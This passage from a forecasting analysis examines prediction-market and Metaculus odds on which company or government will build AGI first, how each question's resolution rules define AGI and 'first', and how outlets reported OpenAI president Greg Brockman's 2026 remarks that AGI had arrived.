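Metaculus' own forecasts of the date show no comparable increase. The oldest figures in the table come from a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The October 2025 figures appeared beside a related question by the user Anthony (2020), and the later ones come from Metaculus' lists of questions.

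| Date of forecast | Median date of AGI | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 | April 2038 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 | June 2045 |
| 7 June 2026 | December 2032 | not shown | not shown |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 | June 2041 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 | October 2036 |

The median arrival date hardly moved while Anthropic was gaining. If "early" means before mid-June 2033, the chance of an early arrival was 50% in October 2025 and about 51% in June 2026. By the formula, that change would add a third of a point to the leaders' share, which actually rose 6.7 points.

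A fixed date may be the wrong test, however, because a newcomer's chances depend on how much time is left, and eight months had passed. Assuming that the probability is spread evenly between the dates in the table, the chance of AGI within six years of the forecast rose from about 41% to 46%. That adds 1.6 points to the leaders' odds, or about a quarter of their gain. Windows of five to ten years all give between one and two points. Even under the more extreme assumption that the leaders were certain to win an early race and had only a 30% chance in a late one, the effect would be about three points, less than half of their gain.

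The comparison is imperfect because about 1,900 people forecast the date of AGI, while 78 forecast which organization will build it first. Those 78 could have moved their own expected dates earlier while the larger group's forecasts stayed the same. Even then, earlier arrival would explain only the outsiders' half of the shift, because it gives forecasters no reason to prefer Anthropic to Alphabet or OpenAI.

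During 2025 the median date moved the other way, becoming more than three years later between February and October. A later arrival ought to help outsiders in general. The three leaders' combined share on Manifold did fall, from 67% in April to 65% in November, but only Meta gained. That market also closes at the end of 2029, so a delay from 2030 to 2033 should matter less to its traders.

The second half of 2026 could have provided a better test. The median date in Metaculus' list moved to November 2030, more than two years earlier than in June, and the chance of AGI before mid-February 2033 rose from 50% to about 60%. If the 90% and 55% figures are roughly right, that rise alone should have lifted the leaders' combined share from 81% to 84–85%. The list gives no percentages for the first-to-AGI question, so this prediction remains untested.

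### New forecasters or changed minds?

The odds may have shifted because new forecasters joined, not because existing ones changed their minds. The number of forecasters on the Metaculus question grew from 61 to 78 between November 2025 and June 2026. Under Metaculus' weighting, the newest eleven of the 78 forecasts are enough to control the median, so the 17 newcomers could have moved it on their own.

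Eleven newcomers who each gave Anthropic more than 26% could have lifted its median above that level, even if all of the original 61 forecasters had stayed below 26% and never updated their forecasts. The same eleven could also have lowered the medians for the outsiders, so the entire shift could be due to a change in who was answering.

The newcomers may have differed from earlier forecasters only in when they first answered. Anyone who came to the question in spring 2026 would have formed a first opinion while Anthropic led the Arena leaderboard, whereas someone who answered the previous autumn would have done so while Google led. Model releases could therefore have moved the odds without changing any existing forecaster's mind. In that case, the release and newcomer explanations would both be correct, because the releases would have caused the rise by shaping newcomers' first forecasts.

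If the original forecasters looked at the same evidence and moved to Anthropic, the rise reflects a broad change of opinion. If they merely stopped updating, a few of them could reverse much of the rise by re-entering their old numbers, because a renewed forecast is treated as the most recent. Only the individual forecasts, with the time of each entry, could show which happened. The published medians for the 61 and the 78 are compatible with either.

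## What chance do the platforms give a government or a newcomer?

Metaculus forecasters think a company is about eight times as likely as a government to build AGI first. On Metaculus' question list in the second half of 2026, they gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation (129 forecasters) and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project (97 forecasters). In October 2024, 92 forecasters gave a 4% chance on MaxR's question about universities, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI...*

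The Metaculus odds that a government project will build AGI first have hardly moved, from 10% around the end of 2024 to 11.2% in October 2025. Only three more people joined the question between then and the second half of 2026, while the US government intervened in the AI industry far more than before. The steady 11% may therefore reflect inattention more than a settled view.

### Why the answers add up to more than 100%

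In October 2024 the chances were 89% for a for-profit corporation, 10% for a government project, 10% for a non-profit corporation and 4% for a university. The total of 113% may be valid because one group can fit several descriptions. A company working on a government project would fit two, and OpenAI might too, since it has both a non-profit and a for-profit part.

The odds, which include 89% for part of a for-profit corporation and 10% for a government project, add up to 113%. Across 100 possible futures that match these odds, the first AGI groups would fit 113 descriptions in total. If every group fits at least one description, 13 are extra. No group can fit more than three extra descriptions, so between 5 and 13 of the futures have a group that fits more than one. The overlap would have to be larger if some groups, such as a loose community of volunteers, fit none. But each question has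 its own crowd of forecasters, so some of the 13 extra points may come from disagreement between crowds.

On Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), for-profit groups had 76% in July 2025, governments 15%, non-profits and the open-source community 5% each, universities 4% and "Other" 1%. Transformative AI usually means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The figures total 106%, which overlap between the categories may not explain. The "Other" row suggests that only one answer can be right, and if so, the extra six points arose because nothing forces the separate medians to total 100%.

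Manifold's traders gave academia and non-profits much less. In November 2025, a single option covering universities, academic institutes, independent researchers and non-profits stood at 0.7% in the human-level AGI market. That option excludes the most likely non-profit winner, because OpenAI has its own option whatever its legal form. The market also closes in 2029, while the Metaculus questions can resolve as late as 2099.

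### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Forecasters think a government may well start a huge AGI project, but they doubt it would build AGI first. People usually compare such a project to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. According to Epoch AI, they usually have three features in mind: the US government starts the project, it pools private companies' computing power and other AI resources, and spending on computing reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak.

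The table shows how Metaculus' forecast of the launch date has changed. The October 2025 figure comes from Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020), and the oldest row comes from an earlier Metaculus copy of the same question.

| Date of forecast | Median launch date | 25% chance by | 75% chance by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 19 May 2028 | October 2025 | December 2038 | 71 |
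| October 2025 | 22 November 2027 | not shown | not shown | 89 |
| Second half of 2026 | 19 February 2028 | 10 July 2026 | July 2033 | 91 |

The range is wide. In December 2024 forecasters also put an 18.5% chance on a launch after 2049 or never. In the latest row, the 25% date had probably passed while the question was still open, which suggests some forecasters had not updated their answers.

The median launch date is almost three years before Metaculus' median date for AGI, November 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between the dates in the last row, there is about a 63% chance of a launch by November 2030. If that is also the chance that a project starts before AGI arrives, an 11% chance of a government win means that such a project would win at most 11/63 of the time, or about one time in six. This estimate is rough because different people answered the three questions, but it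 suggests that forecasters expect most state projects to start too late or fall behind the companies.

Manifold's markets on such projects add little information. In April 2026, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* had a 42% chance of Yes by 2027 and 77% by 2030, but only seven traders. A single investment of $10 billion would resolve the market to Yes, as would nationalizing a laboratory worth more than that. Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* requires a trillion dollars of spending on computing and at least 200 researchers at a secure site. It stood at 40% in December 2024, although one trader objected that a trillion dollars was "a very high bar".

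### Who gets the credit when a state and a company both take part?

Governments had 9% in Manifold's human-level AGI market in November 2025, the same as in April. The government option includes government-led laboratories but excludes work that a government funds and a private company mainly carries out. In a collaboration, whoever leads the core research wins. If there is no clear leader, the participant whose option is higher on the list wins, and the government option is seventh of eight, below every company.

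If the United States nationalized Anthropic and officials took charge of the research or moved it to a state laboratory, the government option would win. If the state took ownership but Anthropic's researchers carried on as before, the rules could support either answer. A company bought by another company still wins if it leads the research, which favours Anthropic, but a state-owned Anthropic might also count as a government-led laboratory, so the market's author would have to decide.

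A company that needs federal permission to release its models still counts as a company, because it leads the research. But the controls could make it lose, because the winner in the market is the first to reveal AGI publicly, and a slower rival could do that while the government kept the company quiet. A public demonstration can be enough to win, so blocking only the commercial release might not stop the company from winning.

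If a Chinese company with state money led the work, "Another specific company" would win. If the Chinese government instead set up a national laboratory and hired the company's engineers, the government option would win. On Metaculus' yes/no questions, a state-backed company might count as both a for-profit corporation and a government project. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that its country had AGI. A Chinese official's announcement that the company DeepSeek had created AGI would have counted, but DeepSeek's own announcement would not have.

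These rules can greatly change the odds. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney report a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts put the chance of a US government-led project at 34%, three times Metaculus' figure. They were forecasting the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming someone in the United States builds it by 2035. The workshop counted a project as government-led, even if a private company did all the technical work, as long as the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the result.

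| Form of the project | Workshop's estimate | Likely winner under Manifold's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of laboratories | 14% | Depends on who leads the research |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government |
| Company nationalized partway through and moved to a government laboratory | 4% | The government |
| Company compelled by law | 3% | The company |

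Only the government laboratory and the nationalized company would clearly count for the government on Manifold, and together they have 8%. Adding every consortium brings the total to 22%. The 8% is close to Manifold's 9%, so much of the apparent disagreement could come from how each source classifies contractors and consortia. The workshop's participants were also very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%.

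Past innovations suggest better odds for governments than the platforms give. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the workshop a list of 35 American innovations. Government-led projects produced 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a study of past innovations, gives an illustrative 30–31% chance that it will, though one reader objected that the study applied the idea of "government control" poorly. The 23% seems the most relevant figure, because private companies already have the staff, computers and models that a new state project would need.

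### Government control without a government project

In June 2026 the US government controlled access to two models it had not built. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone (Kahn, 2026). Fable was available again worldwide by 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

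An executive order of 2 June described government review as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need approval in practice. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, that the government had still not published its framework for such reviews in October.

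If Fable 5 had been AGI, Manifold would have credited Anthropic under its rules, even though officials decided for more than two weeks who could use it. The workshop would also have called it a private project, because the government neither decided when to train the model nor acquired it. Readers therefore can't tell who controls the system from an answer of "company" to a first-to-AGI question.

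Other markets cover government control directly. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, on Manifold, distinguishes "hard" nationalization, such as majority state ownership, from "soft" nationalization, which requires federal control in at least two of three areas: management, operations and finance. Requiring approval for every foreign customer would count as control of operations, so the June export controls came close to meeting the standard in one of the two areas needed.

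Proposals for public ownership could meet both. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that in June President Trump raised the possibility of federal stakes in AI companies. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to tax the largest AI companies half of their stock, payable in shares, and give a public fund votes and board seats. Sanders's plan would probably be soft nationalization through management and finance. In the human-level AGI market, a win by such a company would still count as a company's win if its own staff led the research.

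| Event | Chance | Platform, date and participants |
|---|---|---|
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 23% | Metaculus, June 2026, 111 |
| US government takes control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 21% | Manifold, early 2026, 88 |
| Hard nationalization of at least one leading AI company before 2030 | 47% | Manifold, September 2025, 9 |
| Soft nationalization of at least one leading AI company before 2030 | 78% | Manifold, September 2025, 9 |

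The two nationalization figures deserve little weight. Hard nationalization is an extreme form of government control, so it should be less likely than control in general, yet nine traders gave it twice the chance that 111 Metaculus forecasters gave to any takeover. The extra year before the deadline can hardly explain that gap. The larger crowds' figures of 21% and 23% are still about double the chance of a government project building AGI first. They are compatible with that lower chance because a government could take control of a company after it had built AGI, or take over one that never builds it.

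### What "Other" covers

Residual options also cover companies that don't exist yet. On Manifold, "Another specific company" was at 10% in both April and November 2025, and under the rules the company doesn't have to be well known. Manifold has separate options for governments and universities. On Metaculus, "Other" was at 10.5% in June 2026 and may have to cover all of these groups.

If "Other" includes governments, its 10.5% is hard to reconcile with the 11% for a government project, because nothing would be left for newcomers. Forecasters may expect many government projects to be carried out through Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI, in which case the win could be credited to that company instead of "Other". The two groups of forecasters may also simply disagree.

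Catch-all options with similar odds can cover very different groups. In April 2025, "Other" had 9% in Manifold's market on who would lead the AGI race at the end of the year, and "Another specific company" had 10% in the human-level AGI market. But the first market listed Amazon (4%) and "A Chinese company" (3%) separately, and including them brings the total to 16%. The same set of outsiders, including governments and universities, had about 20% in the human-level AGI market.

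Adding a company to the list should take probability only from "Other". Suppose "Other" is at 10% and forecasters think DeepSeek accounts for 4 of those points. If DeepSeek gets its own option, "Other" should fall to 6% and the leaders' odds should stay the same. Someone comparing the page before and after might think forecasters had become less confident in newcomers, even though their views hadn't changed.

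The odds on "Other" can also fall because outsiders' prospects get worse, for example if a promising start-up closes or another year passes without a serious newcomer. The lost probability then goes to the remaining options, so the leaders' odds can rise without any news about them.

Residual options sometimes win. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* was about a competition based on an AI reasoning test. The final crowd forecast gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28% and Google 17%, and "Another organization" won. Entering a prize competition costs a small team far less than training a leading general model, so newcomers probably have a worse chance of building AGI first than of winning such a prize.

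## What do the rules count as AGI, and as being first?

Each first-to-AGI question has its own test for AGI and its own rule for being first, so a company could win one question and lose another with the same system. Some tests are lists of tasks and scores that anyone can check, while others depend on the question writer's opinion.

### Metaculus' four-part test

The most exact test belongs to a question about the date of AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A play-money copy of it, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, gives the rules in full. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

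- Pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person. The participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask questions that would expose a machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people, once it has suitable robotic hardware.
- Average at least 90% on a set of questions from many fields, compiled by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, without falling below 75% in any field.
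- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one answer to each.

The archived copies of Metaculus's first-to-AGI question show its odds but not its resolution criteria, so it is unclear whether it uses the same test. If it does, a system that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the model car would not count. That would help companies that, like Alphabet, work on robots as well as chatbots, and might be one reason Alphabet's odds are higher on Metaculus than on Manifold, where the human-level AGI market doesn't require physical work.

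In other respects the test may be too easy. Its longest tasks are a two-hour conversation and a model kit, so a system could pass without being able to manage a month-long project. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself could pass too. In April 2026 that market gave a 76% chance that the test is too weak, but it had only seven traders, and the outcome depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

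A single system must also have all four abilities, integrated well enough that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or name the car's parts while building it. A company that bundled a separate chatbot, robot controller and coding program would not qualify unless they worked together that closely.

Under the rules that Manifold copied, any of three events can settle the question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four criteria, a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it meets them, or a committee can decide by majority vote. The committee is the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. A company's statement could therefore settle even this capability question, but the company would have to vouch for the four abilities and could not simply say that it had AGI.

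The rules date a system from the day the public first learns of it and its abilities, even if the judgement comes later. Suppose one company describes its system in March, a rival describes another in April, and the committee decides in September that both are AGI. The company that published in March counts as first, even if the rival's system had been running since the previous year.

### Ninety-five per cent of remote jobs

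Manifold's human-level AGI market defines AGI by performance in jobs instead of exams. An AI qualifies if it can match the median human professional in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

Three sample jobs show how much that involves. As a software developer, the AI would have to ask sensible questions about what the client wants, work within large existing programs and estimate how long a task will take. As a computational biologist, it would have to design and run simulations and write papers fit for peer review. As a creator of educational material, it would have to improve its lessons using learners' feedback.

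The test uses remote jobs as of 2024, so it doesn't change if AI later creates or eliminates jobs. But the rules include no list of remote jobs and no method of counting them. If the 95% refers to kinds of job and there are 400 kinds, the AI can fail at 20 and still qualify. If it refers to workers, failing at one very common job, such as answering customers' calls, might disqualify the AI.

Widespread agreement among AI researchers that AGI has arrived overrides the jobs test. The override works in only one direction, since a system that can do the jobs qualifies even if researchers still disagree. They did disagree in the autumn of 2026. The consultancy Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that AGI was here, and accused independent experts of shifting the definition towards superintelligence. Other commentators objected to calling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra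 AGI. Even if researchers agreed that AGI existed, they might not agree on which company had it first.

### One price for two questions

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the human-level AGI market resolves to whoever is furthest along. Each company's odds therefore combine its chance of building AGI first with its chance of merely being ahead when the market closes.

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives in time. The trader gives a company a 35% chance of being first if it does, and a 20% chance of being furthest along if it doesn't. The fair price is:

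0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 20% = 14% + 12% = 26%

Almost half of that 26% price comes from futures without AGI. The company's chance of building AGI first before 2030 is only 14%, so reading the price as that chance nearly doubles it. If AGI is built before 2030, the chance that the company builds it first is 35%, nine points above the price.

Working backwards from a price to a trader's beliefs is impossible without more information. Even if everyone agrees on the 40%, a price of 26% fits all of these combinations:

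| Chance of leading if AGI does not arrive in time | Chance of being first if it does |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 5% |

When OpenAI and Microsoft stood at 29% in November 2025, the odds probably depended more on the fallback than on the race itself. Metaculus forecasts from October 2025 implied a just over 30% chance of AGI before 2030, assuming the probability is spread evenly between the published dates. By early December 2026, the median date on Metaculus was 15 April 2030, which puts the chance of AGI before 2030 a little below 50%. These figures are only a rough guide to Manifold's market because the two platforms use different tests for AGI.

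A change in when traders expect AGI can move a company's price by itself. In the example, increasing the chance that AGI arrives in time from 30% to 50% raises the company's price from 24.5% to 27.5%, even though the trader's opinion of the company hasn't changed. A market that cancelled every trade if AGI didn't arrive in time would avoid this problem. Its price would be 35%, the trader's estimate of the company's chance if AGI does arrive in time. But traders might wait years only to get their stakes back.

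### When the author decides

Manifold's market on who would lead the AGI race at the end of 2025 had no test for AGI and relied on its author's judgement. A model open only to Chinese citizens, for example, would count only if the author could get a reliable sense of its abilities. The author expected to compare mainly chatbots, but said a company with a personal-assistant agent would win if the agent seemed closer to AGI than any chatbot.

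A technical-sounding definition can be just as open to interpretation. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* defines AGI as a single model that can solve any "Human-complete" task. One trader searched for the term and found a 2016 blog post, which the trader called "torture to read", and a passing mention on a web forum. Computer scientists call a problem complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it can be used to solve all the others. On that reading, a machine that could do a Human-complete task could do everything a person can. If the term instead means a task that some human can complete, the model would have to match the best person in the world at everything.

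The same market's other key phrase, "primary product", caused a longer argument, mostly about Google. One trader refused to bet until somebody clarified it. Another put 7,000 mana on Yes, reasoning that Google probably counts because the rules also list OpenAI, whose main product is the ChatGPT website. Nobody settled whether revenue determines the primary product, or whether the test applies at the time AGI arrives.

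Market creators can also leave the platform. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* ran about 25 such markets, one for almost every year to 2048. The creator told traders that no set of criteria had really "clicked" and promised to stay close to the general consensus, but later deleted their account. On the page of *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a user asked traders whether the whole series should adopt the rules of another market, which uses a demanding Turing test.

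In November 2025, a moderator tied Manifold's market on AGI before 2027 to another market on the specific year of AGI. If the second market resolves No for 2026 and every earlier year, the first will also resolve No. If the second resolves Yes for any of those years, the moderators will look into the details. Many of the first market's 309 traders may have bought their shares under the earlier rules. One trader thought the price had fallen because moderators would be "predictably more conservative" than the creator, while another attributed the fall to fading hype.

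The table compares the main rules.

| Question | What counts as AGI | Who or what wins |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the first general AI system | One system with all four abilities | The earliest public description |
| Human-level AGI | 95% of the remote jobs of 2024, or wide agreement among researchers | The first to reveal it, or the one with the most progress by 2030 |
| Leader at the end of 2025 | No test | The best usable models, in the author's opinion |
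| Company that sells access to a model | One model that can do any "Human-complete" task | No rule for deciding who was first |

### Hard cases

The winner of Manifold's human-level AGI market must be the first to reveal AGI with a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. If a company finished an AGI in January but used it only in its own offices, and a rival demonstrated a similar system in June, the rival would win. The secret system would not have counted in the market on the leader at the end of 2025 either.

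The rules differ on how much a company has to show. Under Metaculus' rules, a press release can fix the date if the system turns out to meet the criteria. At the other extreme, Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system only when customers outside the company can use it. A company might therefore meet Metaculus' rules with a press release in January, the human-level AGI market's with a demonstration in March and the Hendrycks market's with a product in June. A rival that released a product in February without announcing it earlier would be ahead of that company in the last two.

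A near-tie is harder to settle. The human-level AGI market has no rule for a tie between independent rivals, since the order of its options matters only for collaborations and mergers. The date of each announcement would presumably decide, but finding out whether a system can do 95% of remote jobs could take months. Recent leads on AI benchmarks have seldom lasted much more than three months, so a second company might have an equally good system before anyone confirmed the first company's claim. It might then be impossible to establish which company reached the threshold first.

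Other questions settle ties in ways that have little to do with who was first. For the 2025 ARC Prize, Good Judgment Open would have favoured the model with the lower cost per task, then, if costs were equal, the organization higher on the list. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* was going to either split the payout equally or follow Kalshi's ruling. Its creator chose the split after a trader pointed out that a tied company does not win under Kalshi's rule. Someone with 100 shares in one of two tied companies would get 50 mana from a split and nothing under Kalshi's rule.

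The same merger can produce different winners in different markets. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's staff then led the work, Anthropic would win in the human-level AGI market. In the end-of-2025 market, Meta would have won as the buyer. If the two had merged as partners, Manifold's rules would have divided the payout in proportion to their values at the time. A company worth $600 billion would have received 75% and a partner worth $200 billion would have received 25%, regardless of which had done the research.

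It can also be unclear who should get credit for a system built on a rival's model. Traders debated this in April 2026 in the Manifold market on which laboratory would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. An outside developer had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 into a simple harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers, and scored about 80% on the public games. The market's creator could see arguments for crediting "Other", for crediting Anthropic and for ignoring such results, but leaned towards ignoring them, fearing that the market would otherwise become a contest to submit a harness for verification first. One trader replied that a harness could not be defined objectively and that the maker of the underlying model should always win.

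An AGI could raise the same dispute if a start-up built it around a rented Claude model. The human-level AGI market's rule about who leads the core research would point to Anthropic, but that rule is for collaborations, and renting a model is hardly one.

Abilities also arrive unevenly. One trader on Manifold said that OpenAI's o3 model could write a better essay than a 16-year-old, but that the 16-year-old would finish a Pokémon game much faster. Suppose company A's system can do 96% of remote jobs but can't assemble a model car, while company B's passes all four of Metaculus' tests but can do only 80% of the jobs. Each company would then have AGI under only one of the two sets of rules.

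The human-level AGI market allows failure in 5% of jobs, but its rules exclude an AI that keeps making critical errors no competent professional would make, however brilliant it is elsewhere. The Hendrycks definition divides intelligence into ten categories worth 10 points each, and Manifold's market requires more than 95 points in total. A system with perfect scores in nine categories and zero in the tenth would fail with 90 points. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 58.

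### Can any wording work?

All of these questions face the objection that well-informed people disagree about whether systems they can already use are AGI. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, described one such dispute in January 2026. The policy analyst Dean Ball had argued that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Cotra and many others who worry about AI's dangers disagreed. Both sides could examine the same model and the same written definition, so forecasters can hardly expect agreement about a system that doesn't exist yet.

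People argue over whether a system meets a broad definition of AGI such as OpenAI's. They can agree that a system passed a more exact definition such as Metaculus', but can still argue over whether that system is AGI. Adding more tests doesn't resolve this, because somebody still has to choose which abilities matter and how much of each is enough.

There may also be no single event to forecast. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* lists many rival milestones. One is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the post predicts will come after the developments that deserve attention. Another is when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to do much about them, which may happen gradually, with no clear date. Different companies could reach different milestones first, in which case "first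 to AGI" would have no single answer, even with full knowledge of what had happened.

Differences between definitions of AGI are a bigger problem for a question about who builds it first than for one about when it arrives. If two definitions give dates six months apart, a forecast of the year is still roughly right, but the choice of definition can change which company counts as first when two companies are three months apart.

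### Would a measurable threshold do better?

Cotra suggests setting clearer milestones, and the ARC-AGI-3 market shows the benefit. Its outcome depends on a public leaderboard of verified results, so nobody has to decide what intelligence is. In May 2026 OpenAI was the market's narrow favourite at 32%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which lets a model keep its reasoning between requests. Both were the highest scores so far, and both were above 50%, so traders didn't need to agree on which harness should count.

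They might easily have needed to. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.6% at medium reasoning effort. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much the older GPT-5.6 Sol gained from retaining its reasoning and condensing long histories. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

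By December the choice of harness also determined which company was ahead, according to the scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Google's model scored far above the 50% threshold with one harness and just below it with the other. A threshold question therefore needs to specify the test setup as well as the score, and its author has to do this before knowing which organization the choice will favour.

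The bigger problem is that a high score on ARC Prize's benchmarks doesn't establish that a model is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses its benchmarks to measure how far AI still is from that. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, but people still disagreed about whether it was AGI. In October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that the scores did not settle whether the model met the economic standard in OpenAI's definition, and that OpenAI had published no result for it on GDPval, a test of professional work.

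Specialists can also win narrow contests. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, although none of the first-to-AGI questions lists it as a contender. A threshold that seems a good proxy for AGI when a question opens may also be obsolete long before the question closes. The best score in the competition on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and the organizers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

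The Hendrycks score is a compromise. It covers many abilities and still produces a number, but some certainty is lost because Hendrycks's team, or a third party using comparable methods, has to score each new model. Manifold's rules require the result within six months of the model's release, so a system that deserved to pass would not count if nobody scored it in time.

### If the same company would win anyway

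The best defence of first-to-AGI questions is that the definition matters only if it changes the winner. If one company were two years ahead of everyone else, its AI would probably pass Metaculus' four tests, do 95% of remote jobs and top the Hendrycks score before any rival's AI did any of these. The company's odds would then mean much the same under any reasonable rules.

The more often two definitions would produce different winners, the more a company's chance of winning can differ between them. If the same company would win under both in 80% of possible futures, any company's chance can differ by at most 20 points, because only the other 20% of futures have different winners. A company with a 35% chance under the first definition would then have between 15% and 55% under the second. If the winner would be the same in 95% of futures, the range narrows to between 30% and 40%.

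The odds from 2025 partly support this defence. Google's odds were almost the same in two Manifold markets with very different rules, as were Anthropic's, and the same three companies led on both Metaculus and Manifold. But the favourite varied. OpenAI and Microsoft led in the human-level AGI market, while Google led on Metaculus and in the two other Manifold markets that The Information mentioned.

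Some of that variation comes from differences in the crowds and closing dates, so it can't show how much the definitions matter. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are better evidence because the models and games stayed the same and only the harness changed. Anthropic led in one column and OpenAI in the other. If the leaders are still this close when AGI arrives, the wording could decide which of them counts as first, though it would rarely make an outsider first. The defence therefore works much better for the combined odds of the three leading companies than for the order among them.

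## What happened when OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived, but he did not declare it on OpenAI's behalf. The rules of announcement questions, which depend on a company saying that it has AGI, don't cover a president's personal opinion.

### What Brockman said

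At the launch briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report in the technology news site The New Stack that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reproduces. *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) gives the fullest version of his answer on whether Astra itself qualifies. Brockman left readers to decide for themselves and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

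A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman did not answer yes or no, The New Stack reported. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended by telling the reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era."

Brockman was just as vague about which model had reached AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in pieces, and that he thought it was reasonable to call Astra the first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that most people's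 threshold for AGI might be crossed by the previous model, Astra or the next one. If it is the next one, OpenAI had not yet released an AGI by most people's standards when he spoke. He repeated the remark about the AGI era in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, which Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reported on 15 September.

OpenAI was more reserved in its own text. The opening of *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world but doesn't mention AGI. Android Authority noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to a press report summarized in AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

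Journalists reported the same few sentences as different claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that Brockman said Astra qualifies as AGI. Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reported that he believed the industry had entered the AGI era. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* attributed the claim to OpenAI itself.

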